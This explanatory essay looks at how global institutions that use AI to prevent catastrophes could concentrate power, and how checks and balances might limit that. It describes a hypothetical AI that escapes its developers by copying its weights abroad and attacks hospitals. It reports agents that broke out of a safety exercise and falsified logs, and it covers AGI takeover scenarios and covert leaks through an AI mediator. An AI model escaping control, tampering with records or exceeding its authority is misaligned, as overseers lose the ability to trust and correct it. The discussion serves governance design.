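# Checks and balances in global institutions that use AI to prevent catastrophes

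## What these institutions would do and how they could concentrate power

Catastrophic failures are events that could kill very many people or permanently remove human control, and that are too large or too fast for any one state to prevent alone. Examples include an AI system that escapes its developers' control, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear escalation. Several proposals would have states act together against these events through an international body in which AI systems do part of the detecting, negotiating, verifying, deciding or executing. This is AI-mediated coordination. A body strong enough to prevent catastrophic failures may also be strong enough to dominate its members, or to let somebody else dominate them. No such body exists as of December 2026, so the evidence on how one would behave comes from draft treaties, older international organisations, experiments with AI systems,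 and arithmetic.

Suppose a company is training a new AI system, which takes weeks or months of computation. Partway through, the system gets out of its test environment and copies its model weights, the numbers that make it up, to rented servers in ten countries. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the system, so the copies keep running after the company shuts down the original. They start breaking into hospital and power networks, and governments have a few days to stop them.

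The case is invented, though parts of it have happened on a small scale. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) built on models from the American company OpenAI broke out of a safety exercise and into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, put their number at nearly 700 and reported that they had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached nonpublic files on a government health-statistics portal. An Australian review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

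Ten governments acting separately could fail even if all of them tried. The company's home government can order it to stop but has no authority over a server hall abroad, and nobody can recall model weights that have left the developer's control. Many of the ten would not understand the problem. A UN scientific panel found in July that most countries, advanced economies included, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The companies know more. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that private firms control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

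The whole response can fail because of its weakest country. Suppose each of the ten governments has a 90% chance of shutting down the copy on its own soil in time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If shared warnings and technical help raised each government's chance to 99%, the joint chance would rise to about 90%. These figures are made up, and real failures would often have a common cause. An engineered outbreak has the same structure, because one country that misses its first cases can reinfect the rest.

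Governments may also choose not to halt their own laboratories because they expect to fall behind if a rival carries on. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the United States and China as being in this position. But a government can stop the run by itself while the weights are still in one building in its country, if it knows about the danger and wants to act.

### Five jobs for the AI

In the case of the escaped system, an international body could use AI for any of the following:

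- Detect: search network traffic, data-centre records and incident reports for signs of the copies.
- Negotiate: draft terms that all ten governments could accept, such as who shuts down what and who pays.
- Verify: check logs and hardware records to see whether each government did what it promised.
- Recommend: compare the options, for instance cutting network links or seizing servers, and forecast the effects of each.
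- Execute: carry out the decision by revoking access credentials or switching off computing clusters.

If people check an alarm before they act on it, an error in detection may lead to nothing worse than a wasted inspection, while an error in execution may switch off a hospital. Detection and other less dramatic jobs still carry influence, because a council that sees only the alerts an AI system has selected can act only on those.

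### Four places where power can collect

The staff would run the detection systems and write the briefings. Governments that lack the expertise to assess an advanced model would also be unable to check a staff report about one, and in an emergency the experts' interpretation of the evidence could effectively become the decision. This inference from the UN panel's finding on expertise is untested because no international AI agency has existed yet.

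A dominant member state could control the body from outside, whatever the voting rules. According to the panel's figures in The Standard, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A government in that position could withhold chips, data or its companies' models from the body if it opposed the body's decisions.

The company that supplies the AI could also switch it off, as an episode from June 2026 suggests. After a report that users could get around the safeguards on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered their developer, the American company Anthropic, to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days, Biometric Update reported. An international agency that ran on either model would have lost it because of one government's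 order to one company. A supplier could also build in a hidden loyalty, which is a concealed disposition to favour one person, company or state. Many developing countries would be unable to detect it. They depend on technology that they cannot build, inspect or audit, according to *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), WAM's summary of the panel's findings.

The AI system itself may not be a neutral instrument. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the panel found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, that evidence is accumulating of cases in which they already do not, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The falsified logs at Hugging Face matter for verification because an inspector that tampers with its own records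 is worse than no inspector. None of this is evidence that an AI system has tried to take over an institution.

These concentrations of power can overlap. If the strongest member state is also home to the supplier, a rule that balances the states against one another may not reduce the power that state has through the supplier.

### Safeguards and their price

The usual remedy is to split authority up. Five terms describe how, and all of them have counterparts in ordinary life.

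| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed authority | No single person, state, company or AI system can complete a consequential action alone | A safe-deposit box that opens only with the customer's key and the bank's key together |
| Veto point | A step in a decision at which someone can stop it | The planning permit that a family needs before it extends its house |
| Veto player | A person or body whose agreement a decision needs in order to pass | A co-owner who must sign before a flat can be sold |
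| Accountability | A duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences | A club treasurer who presents the accounts to members, who can vote the treasurer out |
| Default | What happens if the deciding body does nothing or cannot agree | A subscription that renews unless the customer cancels |

Every safeguard against abuse can also delay or block an action that people need. Suppose the institution may shut down a computing cluster only if the host government agrees. That rule protects members from a council that wants to cripple a competitor's industry, but it also lets a government shield a company whose AI system has escaped. Dropping the rule would make it harder for governments to shield such companies and easier for the council to abuse its power.

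The June directive illustrates the tradeoff between speed and review. One government acted without waiting for other states to agree, and Biometric Update noted that it was unclear what evidence supported the restriction and how anyone could review it. A review beforehand might have produced a narrower measure. But if the flaw had been as dangerous as officials feared, people could have misused the models during that review.

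The effect of a veto depends on the default. Blocking a council vote protects a suspicious training run if the run can continue until the council stops it, but keeps the run paused if it needs the council's clearance to resume. Designers can also reduce the number of members who can block a decision alone. One example, cited in an IPS Journal commentary, is the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, under which country assessments pass by consensus minus one, so a single country cannot block them.

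### What exists in December 2026

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms independently of governments and companies. The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. According to the web page summary of its *Preliminary Report*, governments need evidence before they can regulate AI well, but clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. The panel's role is scientific rather than regulatory (Engadget, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*). It can tell governments that a type of system is dangerous, but it has no power to stop anyone from training one.

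Governments discussed the assessment at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and will hold the second in New York in May 2027. A forum with ten months between meetings can build agreement on principles, but it could not handle the escaped system.

The Security Council has more legal force because it can bind all UN members, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a decision. When the Council took up AI in September 2026, it heard from the heads of AI companies and from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel. The commentary in IPS Journal complained that nobody from civil society spoke, that the only speakers from the Global South were member states' representatives, and that many Council members were anxious not to intrude on other UN agencies. The meeting did not answer the commentary's question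 of who is in charge if something goes wrong.

The United States and China are preparing a communication channel for AI incidents. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed on the channel and on another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for alerting the other side, and probably dedicated technical staff. As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place, and the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert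 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Two days later Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

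On 21 September, Finland and Norway issued the proposal that comes closest to creating a new institution. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. At publication, 21 leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it, and it remains open to more signatories. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

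The call uses the cautious verb "explore", and it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. The text also gives AI no part in the institution's own work. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on, and that governments could enforce existing laws against them now, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Enforcing existing laws could work against companies within reach of European or American law, but it would help less in a country that hosts a stray copy of a model and lacks the laws and engineers to deal with it.

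At a summit in Barbados in November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants the framework by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. A vote later that month suggests this will be hard. A General Assembly committee approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 to 57, over American and EU objections. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported 47 abstentions, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported 42. Russia drafted the text, which leaves out military uses and goes to the full Assembly in December. At the Asia-Pacific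 summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress on global rules only once a crisis has made inaction too damaging, because a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens vetoes. They cite the nuclear safety norms that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2008 crash. If they are right, states will be most willing to hand over real powers during a crisis, when they will also have the least patience for checks on those powers. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want treaty texts prepared in advance, along with national crisis powers that have fixed triggers and are under democratic control.

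## Deciding what to centralise and what to leave with states

Anyone who drafts a treaty in advance has to decide first which jobs go to a common body and which stay with governments, and the answer can differ from job to job. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into eight functions and spreads them over four institutions, most of them modelled on existing ones. Six functions matter most for preventing catastrophes: scientific assessment, standard-setting, verification, enforcement, emergency response and building AI itself.

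### What a single body would gain and risk

A single scientific assessment of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are gives governments a common starting point and helps those without experts of their own. But if the experts make a mistake, it misleads every government that relies on them. Ho and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, as a precedent. They expect an AI version to struggle because there is little research on advanced AI to summarise and because governments will try to politicise the work.

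Common standards stop developers from moving to the country with the loosest rules. Suppose one country caps the computation used to train an AI system, and another allows ten times as much. A company can train its model under the looser cap, and the model will then run anywhere. But a bad common standard also applies everywhere. Ho and colleagues doubt that a standard-setter could keep pace with AI, and they list limiting its remit among the main difficulties. A powerful member could also push for standards that its own companies already meet.

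Verification checks whether governments and companies keep to the rules. With a joint inspectorate, a government need not admit separate teams from each of its rivals, and small states receive findings that they could not gather themselves. Nuclear inspection already works this way on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). But a joint inspectorate that misses or deliberately ignores a violation misleads all its members at once. Its inspectors would also learn commercial and military secrets.

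Enforcement covers sanctions, export bans and, at the extreme, force. It works better when states act jointly, since an embargo on AI chips fails if one supplier keeps selling. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based organisation, points to the World Trade Organization's binding arbitration as a precedent. But a body with the power to punish governments can also use that power to blackmail them. A body that has no forces of its own and depends on its members to carry out penalties is harder to abuse, but it is also weak against its strongest members.

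In an emergency, governments that act separately can get in each other's way. One of the ten governments hunting the escaped AI system might cut a network link that another was using to trace the copies. A common command could coordinate their steps, but a mistaken order would affect all ten countries. Public health combines central rules with national action. The International Health Regulations set common rules for reporting epidemics and tracing their sources, as the World Internet Conference notes, while national authorities do most of the practical work.

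A joint project to build advanced AI could share the benefits with poorer countries and reduce the pressure to race. But Ho and colleagues warn that a technology people can also use to do harm would be hard to distribute widely. If the same organisation built the most capable systems and policed everybody else's, it would have an interest in being lenient with itself and strict with its competitors.

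### The case for a central authority

The best-known argument for strong central power is older than today's AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but cannot put them back. His argument runs roughly as follows:

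1. If technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".
2. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even crimes that almost everyone condemns. No mechanism reliably solves problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. And motives vary so much that some people or governments will act destructively.
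3. Secrecy, limits on materials, deterrence and attempts to change people's motives work against some dangerous technologies but not against all of them.
4. Better policing inside a country can stop individuals. It cannot stop a government that has strong reasons to do the damage itself, or that refuses to police its own territory.
5. A general ability to survive such technologies therefore requires both extremely effective policing within states and a global authority that can make every state comply.

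The first premise is the vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

Two of Bostrom's cases explain why he wants an authority above states. In one, a new weapon gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, so each government is tempted to attack even though all would be better off if none did. A global authority could ban the weapon and inspect for it. In the other, a single person can start a pandemic that kills billions, so one country without adequate controls is enough for disaster. Bostrom would count that country as delinquent even if it refused surveillance because its constitution protects privacy.

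The strength of the argument depends heavily on the first premise, which Bostrom calls an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance and world government because he thinks readers already know them, but he says that an overall judgement would have to include them.

Even if every premise holds, one body need not do everything. Bostrom leaves the policing of individuals to states and has the global authority make sure they do it. He also accepts narrower measures against dangers that people already understand. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Central power is most needed where one uncooperative country can ruin everyone else's efforts.

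A newer argument starts from the possibility that a world government could arise unplanned. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a working note from the research group Forethought, considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. If the system does what its makers want, the project's governing board will by default decide whose instructions it follows. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough to produce systems far beyond human ability, the board might control an automated economy and army that no government could resist, which would make it a world government in practice.

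MacAskill and Hadshar argue that anyone who takes this possibility seriously should care who sits on the board, though they do not say that it would be a good thing. They would prefer a coalition of democratic governments to one government or a private company, with temporary rules that the members must renegotiate after a set number of years. Countries outside the coalition would share in the benefits and receive credible assurances about their sovereignty. They hold these conclusions weakly and do not claim they are right all things considered. They acknowledge, for example, that a push for government control might concentrate power further, because companies face more checks than governments do.

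They want several governments involved partly because that makes a takeover of the project less likely. For illustration, they assume a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If a takeover would require four such leaders to conspire, and their impulses are independent, the chance that all four have them is 0.2^4, or 0.16%.

This calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the four leaders would turn independently of one another. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a war or a worldwide panic turns all four at once. The risk of a takeover is then at least 5%, about thirty times the original figure. A commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's note, writing as Ebenezer Dukakis, raised a similar worry. The commenter argued that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own compatriots, so a single political movement could win power in several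 member countries and then control the coalition.

The scenario also requires AI progress to be very fast, to continue for a long time and to stay inside one project. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody knows whether these conditions will hold. Other countries might threaten war or withhold parts for chip factories until the leading project shared its model weights. Even if the scenario is unlikely, the argument matters to designers because a treaty body given the job of building AGI could end up with powers that its members never voted to give it.

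### The case against, and the network alternative

People living under a bad government can now compare it with others, flee to another country or get help from abroad, but they would have none of these options under a bad world government. Bostrom himself writes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress could end for good, because the rulers might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. *Farewell to Westphalia*, a 2025 book on alternatives to the nation state, also warns that global structures meant to fix the faults of national sovereignty can reproduce those faults on a larger scale.

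Some invented numbers help show where the disagreement lies. Suppose any regulator has a 5% chance of being captured per decade. With one central regulator, the risk is 5%. With ten independent national regulators, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, but the chance that all ten are captured is roughly one in ten trillion.

The job determines which of these figures matters. Ten regulators are worse than one when a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, as in Bostrom's pandemic case or when one government lets a copy of the escaped system keep running. But ten are much safer when a single honest regulator is enough to raise the alarm, as in scientific assessment. The ten must also be independent, which they would not be if they all relied on the same AI supplier.

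In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), the internet-policy writer Konstantinos Komaitis wants to build on this kind of independence. He supports the mandatory testing and incident reporting in the Finnish and Norwegian call, but is wary of the new institution it proposes. He would build expertise in many places and connect it, so that governments depend less on AI companies for evidence.

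His model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the technical standards that let networks exchange data. Regional registries hand out blocks of network addresses, and a body called ICANN coordinates domain names and other identifiers. Each has a narrow job, and none can take control of the whole internet.

Security followed the same pattern. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was uncoordinated. A response centre was set up afterwards, but networks, industries and countries also set up their own teams rather than leaving cybersecurity to a single world authority. In 1990 a forum called FIRST began connecting these teams so they could share information and coordinate across borders. For AI, Komaitis would give this role to the growing network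 of national safety and evaluation institutes. An evaluator in Nairobi might notice a problem with local languages that one in Silicon Valley would miss, and a common method would let each check the other's results.

Komaitis admits that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, but this matters more than he allows. An internet response team can examine the traffic on its own network, but an AI evaluator cannot test a company's unreleased model unless the company agrees or a government forces it to. Komaitis wants accredited institutes to have controlled access to models. Somebody would have to accredit the institutes and compel reluctant companies to give them access, so his network would still need some authority at its centre or in the countries where the companies are based.

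A network can also leave nobody in charge. Linked response teams could share descriptions of the escaped system's copies within hours, but they could not order a foreign hosting company to shut down its servers. The World Internet Conference argues that unclear accountability among the many organisations involved in AI already hinders joint action. It proposes a framework centred on the United Nations, but most of the UN work it describes consists of advisory bodies, reports and resolutions, which could not enforce a shutdown.

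Internet governance has a mixed record. *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?* (2020) describes how different bodies long governed different functions of the internet, but notes that this model began to show problems in the 2010s. It worked best while the participants all wanted their networks to connect. Governments that compete over AI may lack such a common interest. A network of separate bodies is therefore well suited to finding and sharing information, but poorly suited to making a participant stop doing something.

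### Common limits with separate inspectors: the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The halt could last decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely. Their draft centralises the rules but not all of the checking.

The draft sets its limits in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform during training. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires neither for smaller ones. A central technical body proposes changes to these limits and the definitions behind them, and a council that initially consists of the United States and China oversees its work.

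These limits have to be common partly because they have to change. If the United States and China each updated them on their own schedule, developers would soon face two different sets. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. The draft lets people own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. If methods kept improving at the same rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about one within two and a half years to keep the danger constant. This is one reason the draft also restricts research.

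For verification, by contrast, the draft has the United States and China each run their own checks and use their own intelligence agencies, while the technical body coordinates inspections and collects declarations from all parties. The body must pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. Before a monitored training run begins, inspectors from both countries must be at the site and approve the run in writing. If the technical body's staff hid a violation, either government could discover it by comparing the staff's report with the raw data and its own satellite images.

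Cold War arms control worked in a similar way. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the later strategic arms treaties, Washington and Moscow verified compliance themselves. Rivals can therefore accept such an arrangement, but Scher and colleagues caution that these precedents do not show it would work for AI, where a violation may be harder to detect than a missile.

Parallel checking protects the two governments from each other and from the staff, but it gives everyone else much less protection. If Washington and Beijing agreed to overlook each other's violations, other members would have no guaranteed access to the unfiltered data that could expose those violations. The draft allows the council to grow but leaves its membership to negotiation. The two sets of inspectors could also make the same mistakes if both relied on the same AI system to search the data.

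The central body would have more power than Scher and colleagues suggest when they say that the draft centralises only the few functions that must be central. Under the draft's articles, the technical body also approves transfers of AI chips, keeps the list of permitted training methods, grants exceptions for uses such as medicine, and can order a pause in a training run that looks dangerous. Council members can veto its decisions, but a company whose chips are stuck at a border would mostly deal with the staff.

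Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up in control of a superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is far off, members would be accepting surveillance now in return for protection against a distant danger. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards only in outline: control by several states, narrow legal powers and transparency.

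### Spreading ownership instead of creating a body

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach to Bostrom's 2019 argument. It proposes that one or more companies build AGI under the laws of their home country, while people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. No treaty body would own or run the companies, although governments could add international agreements.

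In his main example, the company is American. Foreign governments, including rivals, may invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. The US government keeps its power to regulate the company and block unsafe products, but promises not to nationalise it or force foreign investors to sell their stakes. The company places some of its data centres abroad so that no government can seize all of them. If the US government broke its promises, other governments could, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their own territory.

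Bostrom gives three reasons for preferring this to a new public project. First, property law is old and well tested, unlike a purpose-built agency. Second, wealthy and powerful investors in many countries would have a personal interest in defending the arrangement, and rival states could buy into the leading company instead of racing it. Third, the world could adopt the model soon because it resembles the present situation. A United Nations project might include more people, but Bostrom doubts that today's powerful states would fund one or that it could move quickly enough to compete.

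He also argues that it would be fairer than a national project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the worldwide figure would be about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population and everybody else would have nothing. Both distributions are extremely unequal, though, and an international project that gave everybody an equal stake would score far lower if states could agree on one.

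Owning shares is also different from having voting power. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one each, the holders of that 1% would cast about 91% of the votes. Bostrom wants voting rights to be widely spread too, but the model does not ensure this.

Open global investment mainly determines who builds and owns the AI, and it would help little in an emergency. A Brazilian pension fund that owned part of the company could vote at the annual meeting, but it could not shut down an escaped copy in a third country. The host government would also keep much of its leverage. For instance, foreign shareholders in Anthropic could not have reversed the June directive. Shared control over safety would require a treaty as well as shared ownership.

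### A test for each function

Two questions help to decide which functions to centralise. The first is whether the function fails if two bodies do it differently. If it does not, there is little reason to accept the risks of a single body. The second is whether anyone can reverse a wrong decision. If nobody can, one body should not be able to make the decision alone, even when the rules have to be the same everywhere. The table applies both questions to the six functions. The answers are judgements based on the arguments above, since no AI institution has tested them.

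| Function | Does it fail if two bodies do it differently? | Can somebody reverse a wrong decision? | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | No. Disagreement helps to expose mistakes | Usually, by publishing a correction | Several independent assessors who share methods and data |
| Standard-setting | Yes for hard limits, because developers can choose the looser one. Much less for local uses of AI | A limit that is too strict, yes. A model trained under a loose limit may already have spread | A few common limits with regular review, and national rules for the rest |
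| Verification | No, if all inspectors see the raw data | A missed violation, if another inspector finds it in time. A leaked secret, no | Common methods and at least two independent inspectorates |
| Enforcement | Often. One lenient state can shelter an offender | Sanctions, yes. The destruction of a data centre, no | Common minimum penalties that states carry out, with several consents for anything irreversible |
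| Emergency response | Yes, if one surviving copy or outbreak can restart the crisis | A brief disconnection, often. Deaths caused by a shutdown, no | Central coordination with narrow powers, while states act on their own territory |
| Building AI | Not in itself, though competing projects may race | Perhaps not, if the project gains a decisive lead or its weights leak | Separate from the body that polices AI, with ownership and control spread widely |

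Some functions need to be split further before the questions have clear answers. A cap on the largest training runs has to be the same everywhere, but a rule on how hospitals may use AI can differ between Kenya and Norway without endangering other countries. Within enforcement, members could let a central body suspend chip deliveries for a few days because it can resume them, but that reason doesn't extend to bombing a data centre, which can't be undone.

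Building AI is the hardest case. Competing projects can produce a dangerous race, which is a reason to merge them. But a merged project that went wrong would have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and if MacAskill and Hadshar are right about its possible power, no government could regain control of it. Bostrom leaves open whether one company or several would be better. A treaty can postpone the choice by limiting how far any project may go, as the MIRI draft does, but only while its members can detect projects that ignore the limit.

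## Deciding what the AI may do and what people must decide

Once a designer has settled which jobs go to a common body, the next choice is how much of each job to hand to AI. A promise to keep humans involved, like the one Trump and Xi reportedly made about military AI, leaves this open, because involvement can mean anything from writing an order to watching a screen while a machine carries it out. A scale with four levels makes the choice more exact:

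1. Inform: the AI gathers and summarises information, and people do the rest.
2. Recommend: the AI proposes an action, and nothing happens until a person approves it.
3. Act unless stopped: the AI announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless a person objects.
4. Act alone: the AI acts, and people find out afterwards.

Levels 2 and 3 differ in what happens when nobody responds. If the officer on duty is asleep, a shutdown that the AI recommends at level 2 does not happen, but one that it announces at level 3 does. Level 3 turns into level 4 when the AI works faster than people can check. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check each server the AI wants to disconnect, and the AI announces 30 disconnections an hour. The officer can check 12 of them, and the other 18 go through unexamined.

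AI agents exceeded what their operators had authorised in several incidents in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. A treaty that sets an AI's level of authority therefore has to be backed by accounts and hardware that prevent the AI from going beyond it.

### A level for each step

The table applies the scale to the hunt for the escaped AI system. The entries are judgements based on speed, reversibility and the harm an error would cause, and no institution has tried them.

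| Step | Highest level for the AI | Time available | Can anyone undo an error? | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Act alone in searching records and raising alarms | Seconds to minutes | A false alarm, yes. A missed sign, only if someone else notices it | A wasted inspection, or copies that spread unseen |
| Assess | Recommend | Hours | Yes, until somebody acts on the assessment | High, because every later step builds on it |
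| Propose | Recommend, alongside options that people have written | Hours | Yes, until the vote | The council overlooks the best option |
| Decide | Inform | Hours to days | Often not | Deaths, a conflict between members or a crippled industry |
| Execute a reversible step, such as pausing a cluster for six hours | Act unless stopped, within a list that people have approved | Minutes | Mostly | Lost computing time, if hospitals and power networks are off the list |
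| Execute an irreversible step, such as wiping servers | Recommend, with a person giving each command | Hours | No | Lost evidence, or serious harm to a member that broke no rule |
| Review | Inform, with a different AI system from the one under review | Weeks | Yes, by reopening the review | The institution repeats its mistake |

Detection gets the highest level because people cannot read the data themselves, but people should still decide how sensitive the AI is and how many analysts to hire. Suppose the AI scans a million harmless log entries a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, which makes 1,000 false alarms. Twenty analysts who spend 20 minutes on each alarm can deal with 480 in an eight-hour shift. The institution must then either hire more analysts or make the AI less sensitive, and a less sensitive AI will miss more real copies.

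The council's decision gets the lowest level of automation. People do not always judge better than machines, but a wrong decision may be irreversible, and governments can demand an explanation from a council member and replace the member if the explanation is bad. The main objection is that people may decide too slowly. The six-hour pause partly addresses this by giving the council time to meet without committing anyone to a permanent measure.

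Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems could even enforce some treaty provisions. After the incidents of 2026, a government would need strong evidence of robustness before letting an AI system punish it for violating a treaty.

### AI as negotiator, mediator and inspector

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes several tools that would put AI between the parties to an agreement. In one of these, automated negotiation, each government has its own AI delegate, which reads the government's documents, asks officials about their priorities and chooses a bargaining strategy. The delegates give their side's private information to a neutral AI mediator, which searches for terms that every side would accept and proposes them. Each delegate then brings its government a draft, with an analysis of how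 hard it would be to get better terms.

Such a mediator could find deals that diplomats miss. For example, one of the ten governments might refuse foreign inspectors because they would discover how badly it monitors its own networks. If it could admit this to the mediator alone, the mediator might propose technical help from a country the government trusts.

But governments would have reasons to lie to the mediator. Suppose country A will stop a training run for compensation of at least $40 billion, and country B would pay up to $60 billion. The mediator proposes the midpoint of the figures the two countries report. If both tell the truth, the price is $50 billion and each side gains $10 billion. If only A lies and claims it needs $50 billion, the price rises to $55 billion and A gains another $5 billion. But if B also lies and says it can pay only $45 billion, the mediator finds no overlap,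 and a deal that would have helped both sides fails. Forethought acknowledges that this problem has no complete solution. According to impossibility theorems in economics, a mediator must either tolerate some incentive to lie or give up many good deals. Designers can still try to make lying less profitable or harder to plan.

Confidential monitoring would help after a deal. Suppose country A wants to prove to country B that it is not conducting a banned training run, without revealing what else its data centres do. A and B jointly appoint an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor reads all of A's data and asks for anything that seems missing. It then sends both governments its answers and reports how complete its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards, A's data is erased from the auditor's servers.

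An AI auditor would protect A's secrets, unlike the unfiltered data sharing in the MIRI draft treaty, but B would have to trust the auditor's conclusion without being able to check it.

Even a tiny leak from a trusted intermediary could do serious harm. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that when a program handles secrets for parties who can agree on signals beforehand, limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm, because the parties can use the little that can still leak to send the most damaging fact. For example, a mediator that presents two proposals to B could reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about A through the order in which it lists them. If the question is whether A would give in to a threat, the answer could be more useful to B than thousands of pages of A's files.

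Forethought also proposes having AI arbitrate disputes about whether somebody broke an agreement. The AI would interpret the agreement, collect evidence from both sides, simulate a debate between reasonable views and publish a ruling with its reasons. The losing side could appeal, and appeals could eventually reach people.

These tools are at different stages, and the versions that a treaty body would need do not exist.

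| Tool | What exists | What is missing for use between states |
|---|---|---|
| Group facilitation, in which AI drafts a common position | Experiments with thousands of people, and some commercial services | Tests with parties that have power, secrets and reasons to lie |
| Automated negotiation | Language models that people can try out on low-stakes bargains | Adequate security, and delegates that reliably serve the interests of the government they represent |
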